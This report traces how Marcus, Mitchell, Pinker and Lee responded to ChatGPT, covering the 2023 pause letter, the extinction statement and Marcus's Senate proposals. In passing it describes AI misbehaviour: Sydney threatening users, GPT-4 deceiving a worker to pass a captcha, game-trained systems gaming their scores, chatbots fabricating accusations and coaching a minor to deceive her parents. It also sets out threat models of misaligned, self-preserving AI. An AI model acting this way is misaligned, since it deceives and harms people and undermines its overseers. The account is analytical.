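# What the Skeptical AI Authors of 2018–2019 Did After ChatGPT: Marcus, Mitchell, Pinker and Lee

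## The authors and what they argued before ChatGPT

In four popular books published in 2018 and 2019, experts on minds and machines assured readers that they had little to fear from superintelligent AI. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, wrote *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who was president of Google China before founding a venture capital firm in Beijing, wrote *AI Superpowers* (2018). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who held posts at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). Pinker was the adviser for Marcus's doctoral thesis at MIT, *On rules and exceptions* (1993). The thesis was about how words change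 form, a subject close to an old dispute in psychology over whether neural networks can learn grammar without rules.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public roles of four of these five authors diverged. Marcus campaigned for regulation, while Mitchell debated and tested claims about machine understanding. Lee founded an AI company, 01.AI, and Pinker kept commenting on AI danger from outside the field.

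### The terms of the dispute

Most of the best-known AI advances of the 2010s came from deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks trained on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. To make one tell cats from dogs, engineers supply labelled examples instead of writing rules, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the strengths (the network's parameters) until the outputs match the labels. A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained to predict text, and is the basis of ChatGPT and similar systems. Scaling means improving models by adding computing power, data and parameters. Marcus, Mitchell, Pinker and Lee all doubted that scaling alone would produce a mind.

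The AI systems the four authors wrote about were narrow, each good at one kind of task. As late as 2022, *From So Simple a Beginning*, a survey of the field, described AI systems as "singular task-achieving architectures". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would match humans across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would surpass them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known statement of the worry about superintelligence, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A capability skeptic doubts that current AI methods have reached, or will soon reach, general human-level ability. All four authors were capability skeptics when they wrote these books.

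An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Arguments that AI poses such a risk usually involve misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell (2019) disputes an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose *Human Compatible* appeared in the same season as her book. In the example, engineers tell a superintelligent climate system to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels, and it concludes that the way to do so is to get rid of the people.

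### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who wants to dismiss that story can do so on any of three grounds, and the books often ran them together:

1. AI is weak now.
2. AI will stay weak for a long time.
3. Strong AI would not be dangerous.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Tests can show whether AI is weak now. Saying how long it will stay weak requires a forecast, and in 2019 such forecasts rested on judgments about which abilities were missing and how hard they would be to add. Whether strong AI would be safe is a question about machines nobody had built, and the mistakes of a photo-captioning program in 2018 provide almost no evidence about it.

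Davis, for example, thought that existing AI was weak but that strong AI could be dangerous. Five years before *Rebooting AI*, Davis reviewed Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). The review denied that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit, or that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Davis judged human-level AI to be so far off that limits on research would not interfere with anyone's work in the foreseeable future. But Davis also wrote that "a general artificial intelligence is potentially dangerous", and argued that power grids and nuclear weapons should stay under conventional programs that people understand very well. Davis also wanted any machine with a tendency toward self-preservation to contain an off switch that it cannot reach, and did not object even to rules that would halt research far short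 of human intelligence.

When to start preparing for a danger depends on how long the preparation takes as well as how far off the danger is. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell asked whether anyone would wait until 2068 to begin work if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody knew how long it would take to learn to control a superintelligence.

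### Pinker: intelligence without ambition

Of the four, Pinker argued most directly that strong AI would be harmless. *Enlightenment Now* argues at length that human life has been getting better, and it discusses AI in its chapter on existential threats. Pinker's main argument about AI appears in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article he adapted from the book. He argued that people who fear a robot takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal comes from somewhere else. Humans often want to dominate their rivals because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. An engineered machine need not have that desire.

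Pinker called the misalignment stories "self-refuting" because they require engineers gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but silly enough to give it control of everything without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but not what its makers meant. Pinker saw weighing conflicting goals and reading a speaker's intentions as part of intelligence. In the book, Pinker also pointed to the weakness of existing programs, each of them an "idiot savant", and knew of no project to build an AGI. That last claim was doubtful even then, since Shane Legg, chief scientist of Google's DeepMind, had predicted human-level AI by the mid-2020s. Mitchell cited this forecast as an example of hype in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019).

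Russell answered the argument about motivation by saying that a machine needs no built-in urge to survive or gather resources. Both are useful steps toward almost any goal, since it is hard to achieve an objective if you are dead. Pinker's premise that goals are separate from intelligence also creates a problem for his own case. Bostrom shares that premise, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, and uses it to argue that a brilliant machine might pursue a worthless end. If Pinker is right about it, a machine could understand perfectly well what its makers meant and still have no reason to act on it. Pinker's point about testing is stronger, since engineers do test things, though Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail. In a passage that the forum post *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* reproduces, the philosopher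 Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, accused Pinker of attacking "a small village of straw men".

Pinker feared climate change and nuclear war, but also the habit of predicting doom. In a newspaper essay adapted from the same book, he argued that false alarms can be catastrophic. His examples were the belief in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the mere possibility of an Iraqi bomb, which was used to justify the invasion of 2003. He also argued that people can only worry about so much, and that those who decide humanity is finished may see no point in giving anything up to save it. He put annihilation by AI in the same category as the Y2K bug, the date-coding fault that experts expected to crash computers everywhere on 1 January 2000. False alarms can do real harm, but that counts against a warning only if the danger is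 small, and Pinker granted that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real.

### Lee: the crisis of work

Lee's reassurance rested mostly on his view that AGI was far off. In a passage of *AI Superpowers* quoted by AI and Faith, he wrote that AGI was "many decades, if not centuries, away", that there were no known algorithms for it, and that there was a real possibility it would never come. He repeated the view in a 2020 interview, Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI*, but did not mention centuries. He said AGI would require several advances, each at least as large as deep learning, because machines still lacked abilities including natural-language understanding, common sense, planning and learning from a few examples. He could not guarantee that scientists would fail to make those advances. That same year, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model whose main novelty was learning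 a task from a few examples. Neither the passage nor the interview contains an argument that AGI would be safe if it arrived.

Lee's book argued that AI had passed from an age of discovery into an age of implementation, in which speed, capital and data count for more than new ideas, and that this favored China. But Lee considered the contest between China and the United States less important than what automation would do to both countries. Strategic Finance's *A New AI Social Contract* quotes the book's estimate that within 15 years AI would be technically able to replace 40 to 50 percent of American jobs, and its warning of "tremendous social disorder and political collapse". In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, Lee said it was debatable whether the jobs machines could do would actually disappear in 15, 20 or 30 years, but he called the outcome inevitable.

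Lee said that earlier technologies had given people a century or more to invent new kinds of work, but that AI would give them about a generation. He thought government payments would not be enough, because people also get meaning from their jobs, and he expected depression, substance abuse and suicide among those who lost theirs. He proposed moving people into work that depends on human warmth. For instance, a machine might make a diagnosis while a caregiver with four years' training listened to the patient and explained the result. Pinker agreed with Lee that superintelligence was a distraction, but he thought that same year that jobs would not vanish so quickly and that there would be plenty of work left to do.

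### Marcus and Davis: the wrong road

*Rebooting AI* is about the methods used to build AI. Marcus and Davis explained in InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI* that deep learning works well when there is an immense amount of training data and new cases resemble the old ones. It fails in surprising ways when circumstances change. A self-driving car trained in one city may do badly in another, and a program that has learned to read black letters on white may struggle with white letters on black. Marcus and Davis argued that more data would not fix this. They thought a program needs some knowledge of time, space and causality from the start, and a way to reason explicitly about concepts. It also needs general knowledge of the world that it can apply to any task, so that a robot waiter, for example, knows without being told not to hand a guest a broken glass.

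This is a narrower forecast than Lee's. Marcus and Davis held that deep learning would not lead to human-level AI, which leaves open how soon another approach might. Marcus made the same criticism in a 2022 essay, declaring that deep learning was hitting a wall. Marcus and Davis's reassurance about strong AI was also conditional. According to the publisher's summary of the book, readers need not worry about "machine overlords" if "we are wise along the way". The two told InfoQ that this would involve good engineering, machines with common sense and an understanding of human values, and government regulation. Someone who thinks companies will not be wise could accept all of this and still be alarmed.

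They listed many dangers, including misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists, armies and authoritarian governments, officials trusting it too much, and programs that repeat old prejudices, such as an Amazon recruiting tool biased against women. But their largest concern was that AI's benefits would never arrive, because the public would become frightened or lose patience and because researchers, pleased with short-term successes, would neglect better ideas. They had already suggested regulation in 2019, so Marcus's later campaign for it was more a change of emphasis than of position.

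### Mitchell: brittle machines and too much trust

According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Melanie Mitchell's 'Artificial Intelligence' exposes AI's limits* (2019), Mitchell worked as a doctoral student at the University of Michigan with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter on a program that makes analogies. In Mitchell's 2019 book, Hofstadter fears that intelligence and creativity will prove too easy to mechanize. Mitchell thought both were much harder to mechanize, and cited the failures of existing programs. Google Translate mistook a pig's pen for a writing pen. Vision programs shown a living room began to misidentify other objects when a small elephant was pasted into the corner. Researchers put inconspicuous stickers on a stop sign and made a vision system mistake it for a yield sign. Mitchell argued that such programs do not understand what they process, and that bigger networks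 with more data were unlikely to change that.

Mitchell made all three claims about superintelligence. General AI would take "many decades, if not centuries", a phrase Lee also used. It would not behave like Russell's climate machine, Mitchell argued, because human intelligence is an integrated whole whose emotions, desires and social judgment cannot easily be separated. A machine with general intelligence would develop its goals while living in human society, and common sense would temper how it pursued them. As an illustration, Mitchell borrowed Hofstadter's question of whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. Perhaps it would not, since people cannot directly use their own neurons to total a grocery bill. The illustration is weaker than it looks, because a thinking computer could use a calculator, as people do. Mitchell said of the larger thesis, "I can't prove it". If great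 ability can come without human judgment, the argument offers no reassurance.

Mitchell's pressing worry was that people would give brittle AI systems too much autonomy without knowing where they break. An airport scanner might confuse a traveller with a criminal, or a car might fail to see a pedestrian in odd light. In a passage from the book collected in Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, she says superintelligence should be "far down the list" of near-term worries. Her worry does not depend on any forecast about AGI, and it is compatible with Russell's.

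### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT free on the web on 30 November 2022. Anyone could now type a question in ordinary language and get a fluent answer, which made it harder to persuade the public that AI was weak and revived the argument over how long it would remain so. ChatGPT's ability to write passable essays was little evidence either way about whether a much stronger system would be safe.

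The audience for these arguments changed first. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Marcus wrote in *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) that the world had become "obsessed" and that a huge number of businesses were looking for ways to save time and labor with chatbots. Mitchell had already debated Russell on existential risk in February 2021, in a podcast episode announced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). When the same series returned to the question in 2023, a clear majority of the audience thought AI research was an existential threat, as Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported. People who attend such a debate are not a representative sample of the public, but a capability skeptic now had to win them over.

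Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and rival companies rushed to release their own chatbots. In May, a US Senate subcommittee called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify about how the government should regulate AI. Marcus testified at the same hearing.

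## Why Gary Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter but disputed the talk of extinction

Seven weeks before the Senate hearing, Marcus signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. At the end of May, many researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, but Marcus did not. The two decisions are consistent, because he wanted AI slowed down on the grounds that it was unreliable and spreading fast, and neither concern depends on AI being able to outwit humanity. It is less clear why those concerns led him to sign that particular letter.

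### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, dated the pause letter 22 March 2023 and published it a week later. Elon Musk was among the first to sign, as Kahn reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). The letter later received more than 31,000 signatures.

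The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause, which governments should impose if the labs would not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors, so that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm.

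The 2023 letter called for a pause because of an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or replace humanity. GPT-4 could already write propaganda, but hardly anyone thought it could replace humanity, so the letter combined a complaint about existing products with a fear of future ones.

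Marcus announced his signature as soon as the letter was public. He had not helped draft it, and he asked how anyone would know what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 when OpenAI had published no details of the model's design or training data. But he supported what he called the spirit of the letter, which was to proceed carefully until people better understood the risks and benefits. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered the question about power by saying that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold. It added that other research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there.

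### The danger of mediocre AI

Marcus had been asking for a different kind of pause since February. That month Microsoft added a chatbot, known internally as Sydney, to its Bing search engine. The chatbot talked of harming and blackmailing users, and it told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. In *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, Marcus and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, pointed out that such incidents had occurred months before the public launch. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, when it began producing racist abuse. Now the company was competing with Google, and both were rushing out products that nobody had properly vetted.

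Marcus and Rempel Garner preferred that governments pause "large-scale AI deployment", meaning the release of open-ended chatbots to hundreds of millions of people, and let research continue under rules. They also considered leaving the companies alone and banning AI research outright. Their model was medicine, where a company tests a new drug on a few patients and moves to larger trials only once regulators have seen enough evidence. They cited thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, as a drug that weak oversight had let through.

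The fuller argument came on 28 March, the day before the letter's planned release. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had just told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, and Marcus had spread the remark on Twitter. People who knew him as a critic of AI hype wondered whether he had changed his mind. He had not, wrote Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He still considered LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

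1. LLMs are unreliable. They are prone to hallucination, which means presenting false statements as fact, and their makers have little control over what they do.
2. Companies are giving them to enormous numbers of people and connecting them to other software. A startup called Adept.AI had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool.
3. The damage an agent can do depends less on its intelligence than on its power, and power often comes from access. Marcus's example was "a single idiot with the nuclear codes".
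4. So a system can be unintelligent and still do great harm, either through its own errors or in the hands of criminals.

Marcus called this "MAI risk", for mediocre AI. In a test that OpenAI had described, GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had just warned that LLMs would make phishing faster and more convincing and would help criminals imitate particular people's writing. Marcus added that terrorists using LLMs, perhaps aided by mass propaganda, might set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than the one that causes covid-19. He thought humans might survive, but that "many, many people could die".

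The third step is the most important part of the argument, and it is a good one. It explains how someone could spend years calling these systems stupid and then ask governments to restrain them. The argument is much weaker when extended to nuclear war and pandemics, partly because unreliability can also limit harm. A mediocre model would be little help to someone trying to make a pathogen, which requires accuracy, whereas a phishing message only has to be plausible. The argument is therefore most convincing about fraud and propaganda. Marcus talked about propaganda in Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the information apocalypse looms, expert says* (2023), where he worried that digital manipulation would make the 2024 American election a "train wreck".

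### Does a pause on training follow?

Even if all four steps are right, they support limits on who uses a system and what it can access, but not obviously a limit on training new ones. The February proposal would have let OpenAI train a successor to GPT-4 but not release it to the public. The March letter would have ruled out training it, while leaving Bing and ChatGPT, the sources of nearly every harm on Marcus's list, in use.

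The same premises could support the opposite conclusion. If the trouble with LLMs is that they are unreliable, perhaps engineers should keep improving them. A commenter made this point when Marcus posted a later version of the argument on the forum LessWrong in June 2025. Marcus's book with Davis suggests a reply. If more data and computing power cannot make models reliable, then bigger models will be more widely used without being more trustworthy, and delaying them would do little harm. But the case for the pause then depends on a forecast about deep learning. If scaling does make models more reliable, a pause on training would leave the public using less reliable ones for longer.

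In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus defended the letter mostly on other grounds. He wrote that the signatories had not asked for a ban on AI or on GPT-4, only for "a brief pause on one very specific project" and more research. He added that most critics had proposed no alternative, and that doing nothing was the most foolish option. He was also impressed by the other signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and his opponent in a heated 2019 debate. None of these points shows why bad chatbots would justify a halt in training. Marcus came closer in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, where he called LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for future systems that might be even harder to control. That is a reason to slow the development of stronger models, but it depends on the dangers of strong AI and does not need the premise about mediocre AI.

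Marcus could also have argued that pausing training would indirectly stop releases, because Microsoft and Google were racing each other and any model a lab trained was likely to reach the public soon afterwards. But he seems to have regarded the letter as a gesture. In an interview that May, he admitted that he did not really expect a six-month pause to make a difference. He had signed mainly to stand with other critics of AI, and he would have preferred a pause on deployment.

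He was not unusual in this. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* calls the six-month pause a compromise so diluted that "nobody really supported it", and says the organizers of a debate on pausing AI could not find one person to defend the six-month version. Labs would probably need six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause would leave everyone where they started. No pause followed, and six months later Max Tegmark, the physicist who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected companies to stop and that their executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

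### The charge of hype

The sharpest criticism came from researchers who shared Marcus's low opinion of LLMs. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the first work cited in the letter, was a 2021 paper on the risks of LLMs by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell of this report). On 31 March the four disowned the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They also said they were dismayed at how many computing professionals had signed (reproduced in Axbom, 2023).

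They objected on grounds of responsibility as well as accuracy, because talk of digital minds encourages people to trust the output of these systems and to blame the machine when something goes wrong. According to the summary in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations". The four wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, complained in a post quoted by Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* that the letter offered a speculative future version of each problem and ignored the version "already harming people".

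Marcus agreed that the letter was "hypey", but he did not think this weakened the case for reining in systems that companies were releasing at unprecedented scale. He added that many signatories worried at least as much about short-term risks as about long-term ones. To people who wanted him to rank the dangers, he replied that doctors treat sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer. The institute also denied that it was neglecting present harms, and listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among them.

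The reply about sepsis addresses Narayanan's complaint about priorities, but not the objection from Gebru and Bender, who thought the exaggeration was itself harmful. Their objection is also more awkward for Marcus than for someone like Russell, because the signatories declared that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and Marcus did not believe LLMs were anywhere near general intelligence. He signed because he thought the policy was roughly right, even though he disagreed with this description of the technology.

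By 2025 Marcus was making the critics' argument himself. In the LessWrong post *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?*, he wrote that hyping LLMs is dangerous because it leads people to deploy them where they cannot be trusted. One reader doubted that warnings of doom contribute much to such deployment, since the investors and military officers who make these decisions listen to corporate sales pitches rather than academics. That is plausible, and it would also limit the harm the pause letter could have done.

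Others rejected the letter for different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against the pause in an online conversation with Andrew Ng, described in Ng's *Time to push back on AI pessimism*. Marcus had endorsed LeCun's view that LLMs were an off-ramp from the road to human-level AI, but their shared doubts about the models did not lead them to the same position on the pause.

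Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, asked the signatories in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* whether their reasons for a pause would have applied equally to the printing press, radio or airplanes. Marcus had compared AI with medicine, aviation and cars, and called it "absurd" to exempt AI from the kind of regulation they face. That comparison supports regulation more than a pause, because governments introduced most of the rules for cars and aircraft without halting production.

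### Who signed what

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement, a single sentence titled *Statement on AI Risk*. It places the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released another appeal, for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely and "strong public buy-in".

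| Author | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | Signed | Did not sign | Not among the highlighted names |
| Melanie Mitchell | Not among the highlighted names | Not among the highlighted names | Not among the highlighted names |
| Steven Pinker | Not among the highlighted names | Not among the highlighted names | Not among the highlighted names |
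| Kai-Fu Lee | Not among the highlighted names | Not among the highlighted names | Not among the highlighted names |

Marcus's two entries for 2023 are well supported. The Future of Life Institute lists him among the prominent signatories of the pause letter, and CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported that he did not sign the extinction statement. The evidence for the other entries is weaker, because organizers highlight only some signatories. Still, they tend to highlight famous people, and Pinker, Lee and Mitchell were well known enough to be included. The evidence is weakest for 2025, when the institute's newsletter named about twenty of almost 65,000 signatories. Russell is among the highlighted names for all three documents.

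### From one percent to a hedge

The 1 percent risk of extinction that people sometimes attribute to Marcus comes from his tweet about Hinton, and within days he called the number "just a thought experiment". He wrote that nobody knew how likely such outcomes were, "but it's not 0%". He opened the same post by asking whether AI would kill everyone and answering that neither he nor the reader knew.

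In June, just after the extinction statement came out, Marcus sounded calmer. "I'm not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", he told Jammot in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), because the scenarios were not very concrete. This is consistent with what he wrote in March, since a person can refuse to call a risk zero and still think it too vague to organize policy around. Most of the catastrophes he had described would also fall short of existential risk, since humanity might recover even from a nuclear war that killed a great many people.

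Marcus's reasoning later moved closer to that of people who feared superintelligence. *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* was his reply to a technology journalist who had accused AI skeptics of complacency. He wrote that he would bet a lot on LLMs yielding diminishing returns, but would not bet "the entire species on it". If there was even a 5 percent chance that he was wrong, he argued, governments should start preparing at once, because a global treaty would take years to negotiate. The 5 percent is the chance that his forecast about LLMs is wrong, not the chance of extinction. Like Russell's argument about the asteroid, this one depends on how long preparation takes. Marcus had asked for action in 2023 mainly because present systems were bad, and he now added that he might have underestimated future ones.

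In the LessWrong post of June 2025, Marcus linked catastrophe to AI's inability to follow rules. He argued that an AI that cannot follow the rules of chess cannot be made to obey a law against harming people, and so cannot be safe. He cited tests in which o3, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step, made illegal chess moves although it could explain the rules correctly. Yet he began the post "Not saying we should pause AI", and asked only for a pause on using generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code and other content) in areas where mistakes endanger lives. Several readers complained that the title had promised a case for halting development. One said he instead feared a machine that could follow rules but had no motive to follow human ones. Another suggested that Marcus write "present LLMs", since tests of one model cannot show what later ones will be unable to do.

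### The call for a pause in October 2026

By the summer of 2026 Marcus was again talking about slowing down AI itself. He wrote on X that pausing was "a choice", not an impossibility. On 24 October, Marcus (2026), in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, listed harms that closely resembled his fears of 2023, including phishing, disinformation, non-consensual fake pornography, surveillance, and a wave of computer break-ins that some people were calling "Black October". He did not mention extinction. He concluded that one could easily argue that generative AI had been "a net detriment to society", though he acknowledged that it had affected jobs less than some people expected and that friends of his had gained a lot from it, mainly in coding. The post does not try to measure the harms against the benefits, and it gives the benefits much less space.

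That same month a former engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claimed that no AI can be controlled. Marcus answered in a post that the website Digg reproduced. He accepted the claim for generative AI but denied it for systems such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's leading Go players, and he asked for a pause on generative AI alone. This request fits his views better than the 2023 letter did. The letter's pause was based on how capable a model was, which Marcus never thought was the main problem. His new request covered only generative AI, which he had always considered unreliable.

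AlphaGo is a natural example for Marcus because it combines neural networks, which suggest promising moves, with a conventional search that works out where they lead. The rules of Go are written into the program, so it cannot make an illegal move, whereas o3 could break the rules of chess. But AlphaGo is also safe because it can only play Go. One reader who replied to Marcus on LessWrong recalled that AI systems trained on games by trial and error, as AlphaGo partly was, regularly found ways to score points that their designers had not intended. The reader found it chilling to imagine such a system treating the whole world as a game. Another pointed out that nobody knows how to write rules that capture everything people want. A controllable AI that did the work of an LLM would need rules for nearly everything, while the rules of Go fit on a page.

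## Marcus's Senate testimony and his proposal for an international AI agency

Marcus expected little from a six-month pause, and in the spring of 2023 he put most of his effort into promoting a permanent international agency for AI. He proposed it in a magazine article in April and in testimony to the US Senate in May. He had first suggested the idea before ChatGPT, for almost the opposite purpose.

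### From a research laboratory to a safety agency

In a 2017 *New York Times* article, reprinted by the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Marcus was concerned with AI's slow progress rather than its safety. He complained that robots still fell over while opening doors and that no machine could read as well as a sixth grader. He thought university laboratories were too small to fix this. A machine that reads properly has to parse sentences, connect them with other knowledge and infer what the writer left out, and each of those problems could occupy one laboratory for a lifetime. Companies had the money but spent it on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. Marcus envied the physicists at CERN, the European laboratory where thousands of scientists work together with billions of dollars and share their results with the world. He wanted a similar international project to teach machines to read,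 with the results as a public good.

By 2023 Marcus wanted an institution to keep AI under control. He and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, proposed one in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, published in *The Economist* on 18 April (Marcus and Reuel, 2023). They called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" body supported by governments, large technology companies, universities and the public. They complained of a patchwork of national rules. Governments had adopted 37 regulations mentioning AI in a year, Italy had banned ChatGPT, and Britain proposed to split oversight among several agencies. They thought companies, too, would prefer common rules to building a different model for each country.

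The agency would work on policy and technical tools together. For instance, an employer might give ChatGPT a job candidate's entire file and ask for a judgment, and nobody could ensure that the answer was unbiased. The agency would advise on such uses and develop ways to audit them. It would also build software to measure how much misinformation is circulating and how much of it AI produces, work that might not interest companies because it might not be profitable. And it would keep experts on call for surprises such as Auto-GPT, a new program that let amateurs link unreliable AI systems together to pursue a goal.

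Most of this describes a research institute that also gives advice. But Marcus and Reuel also cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has the right to inspect nuclear sites, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose members take its advice but make their own laws. They did not choose between the two, and said finding the right model would take time.

Two weeks later Hinton left Google and told the *New York Times* that the best hope was for leading scientists to collaborate on controlling the technology. Marcus, who disagreed with Hinton about nearly everything else in AI, welcomed their agreement on this point in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*. He wrote that he had spent all his time since his April TED talk recruiting collaborators, and he asked philanthropists for help.

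### What Marcus told the senators

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. According to his account in the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he thought Microsoft should have withdrawn Sydney, at least temporarily, and when it did not, he largely stopped writing about technical questions and turned to policy.

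Marcus first warned the senators that chatbots could produce persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale, which outsiders would use to affect elections and insiders would use to manipulate markets. Chatbots might also shift their users' opinions without anyone noticing, he said, in ways that depended on training data the companies kept secret. He cited one chatbot that had accused a law professor of sexual harassment, using a nonexistent *Washington Post* article as its source. Another seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide. A third, available to millions of children, had advised a person posing as a 13-year-old on how to deceive her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Marcus also said a lawyer had told him that defendants were starting to dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated.

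These cases show that such failures happened, but not how often they happened. Marcus was more cautious about the distant future. He suggested that AGI might be 50 years away and would then replace a large fraction of human jobs. He also said that long-term risk deserved attention but was not "where we are right now".

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, told the witnesses to stop offering concepts and name two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Marcus named three:

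1. A safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for new medicines.
2. A "nimble monitoring agency" to watch products after release, with the authority to recall them.
3. Research money for AI that can reason about what it is doing and follow explicit principles, instead of money for bigger models.

Marcus told Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, that existing agencies could deal with parts of the problem, but that the country probably needed a new Cabinet-level organization because there were so many risks and so much to keep up with. He also wanted a global body, "something like CERN" but devoted to AI safety.

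Marcus (2023) gave more detail about the plan on 13 June in *Replies to Senate Queries*, his answers to the senators' further questions. A company wanting to release a system widely would submit a safety case, an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. Outside experts would examine it and could demand more data or safeguards. A small release for research would need little more than registration. After a wide release, auditors would look for problems such as bias and medical misinformation. Licenses and watermarks would let investigators trace harm to the company responsible. Marcus also wanted companies to use copyrighted work only with the owner's permission. After perhaps three years, any system that could not identify its sources and pay them would lose access to copyrighted material altogether.

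Under this scheme, products that reach more people get closer scrutiny. At the hearing, Marcus suggested that a company might release a system to a million or even ten million people, find the problems, and only then offer it to a hundred million. That approach makes sense for misinformation and bad medical advice, which do more damage the more people they reach, but less sense for a system that could help someone break into a power company's computers, because a single user could do the damage.

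### What Altman endorsed

Just before the hearing, Altman told Marcus that he liked the idea of an international agency. Marcus (2023) recalled in *Controlling AI* that he was taken off guard, told Altman to say so to the Senate, and was amazed when Altman did. Altman told Durbin that the idea sounded naive but had a precedent in the IAEA. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because it had power over the leading companies and the supply of advanced chips for training the largest models was limited.

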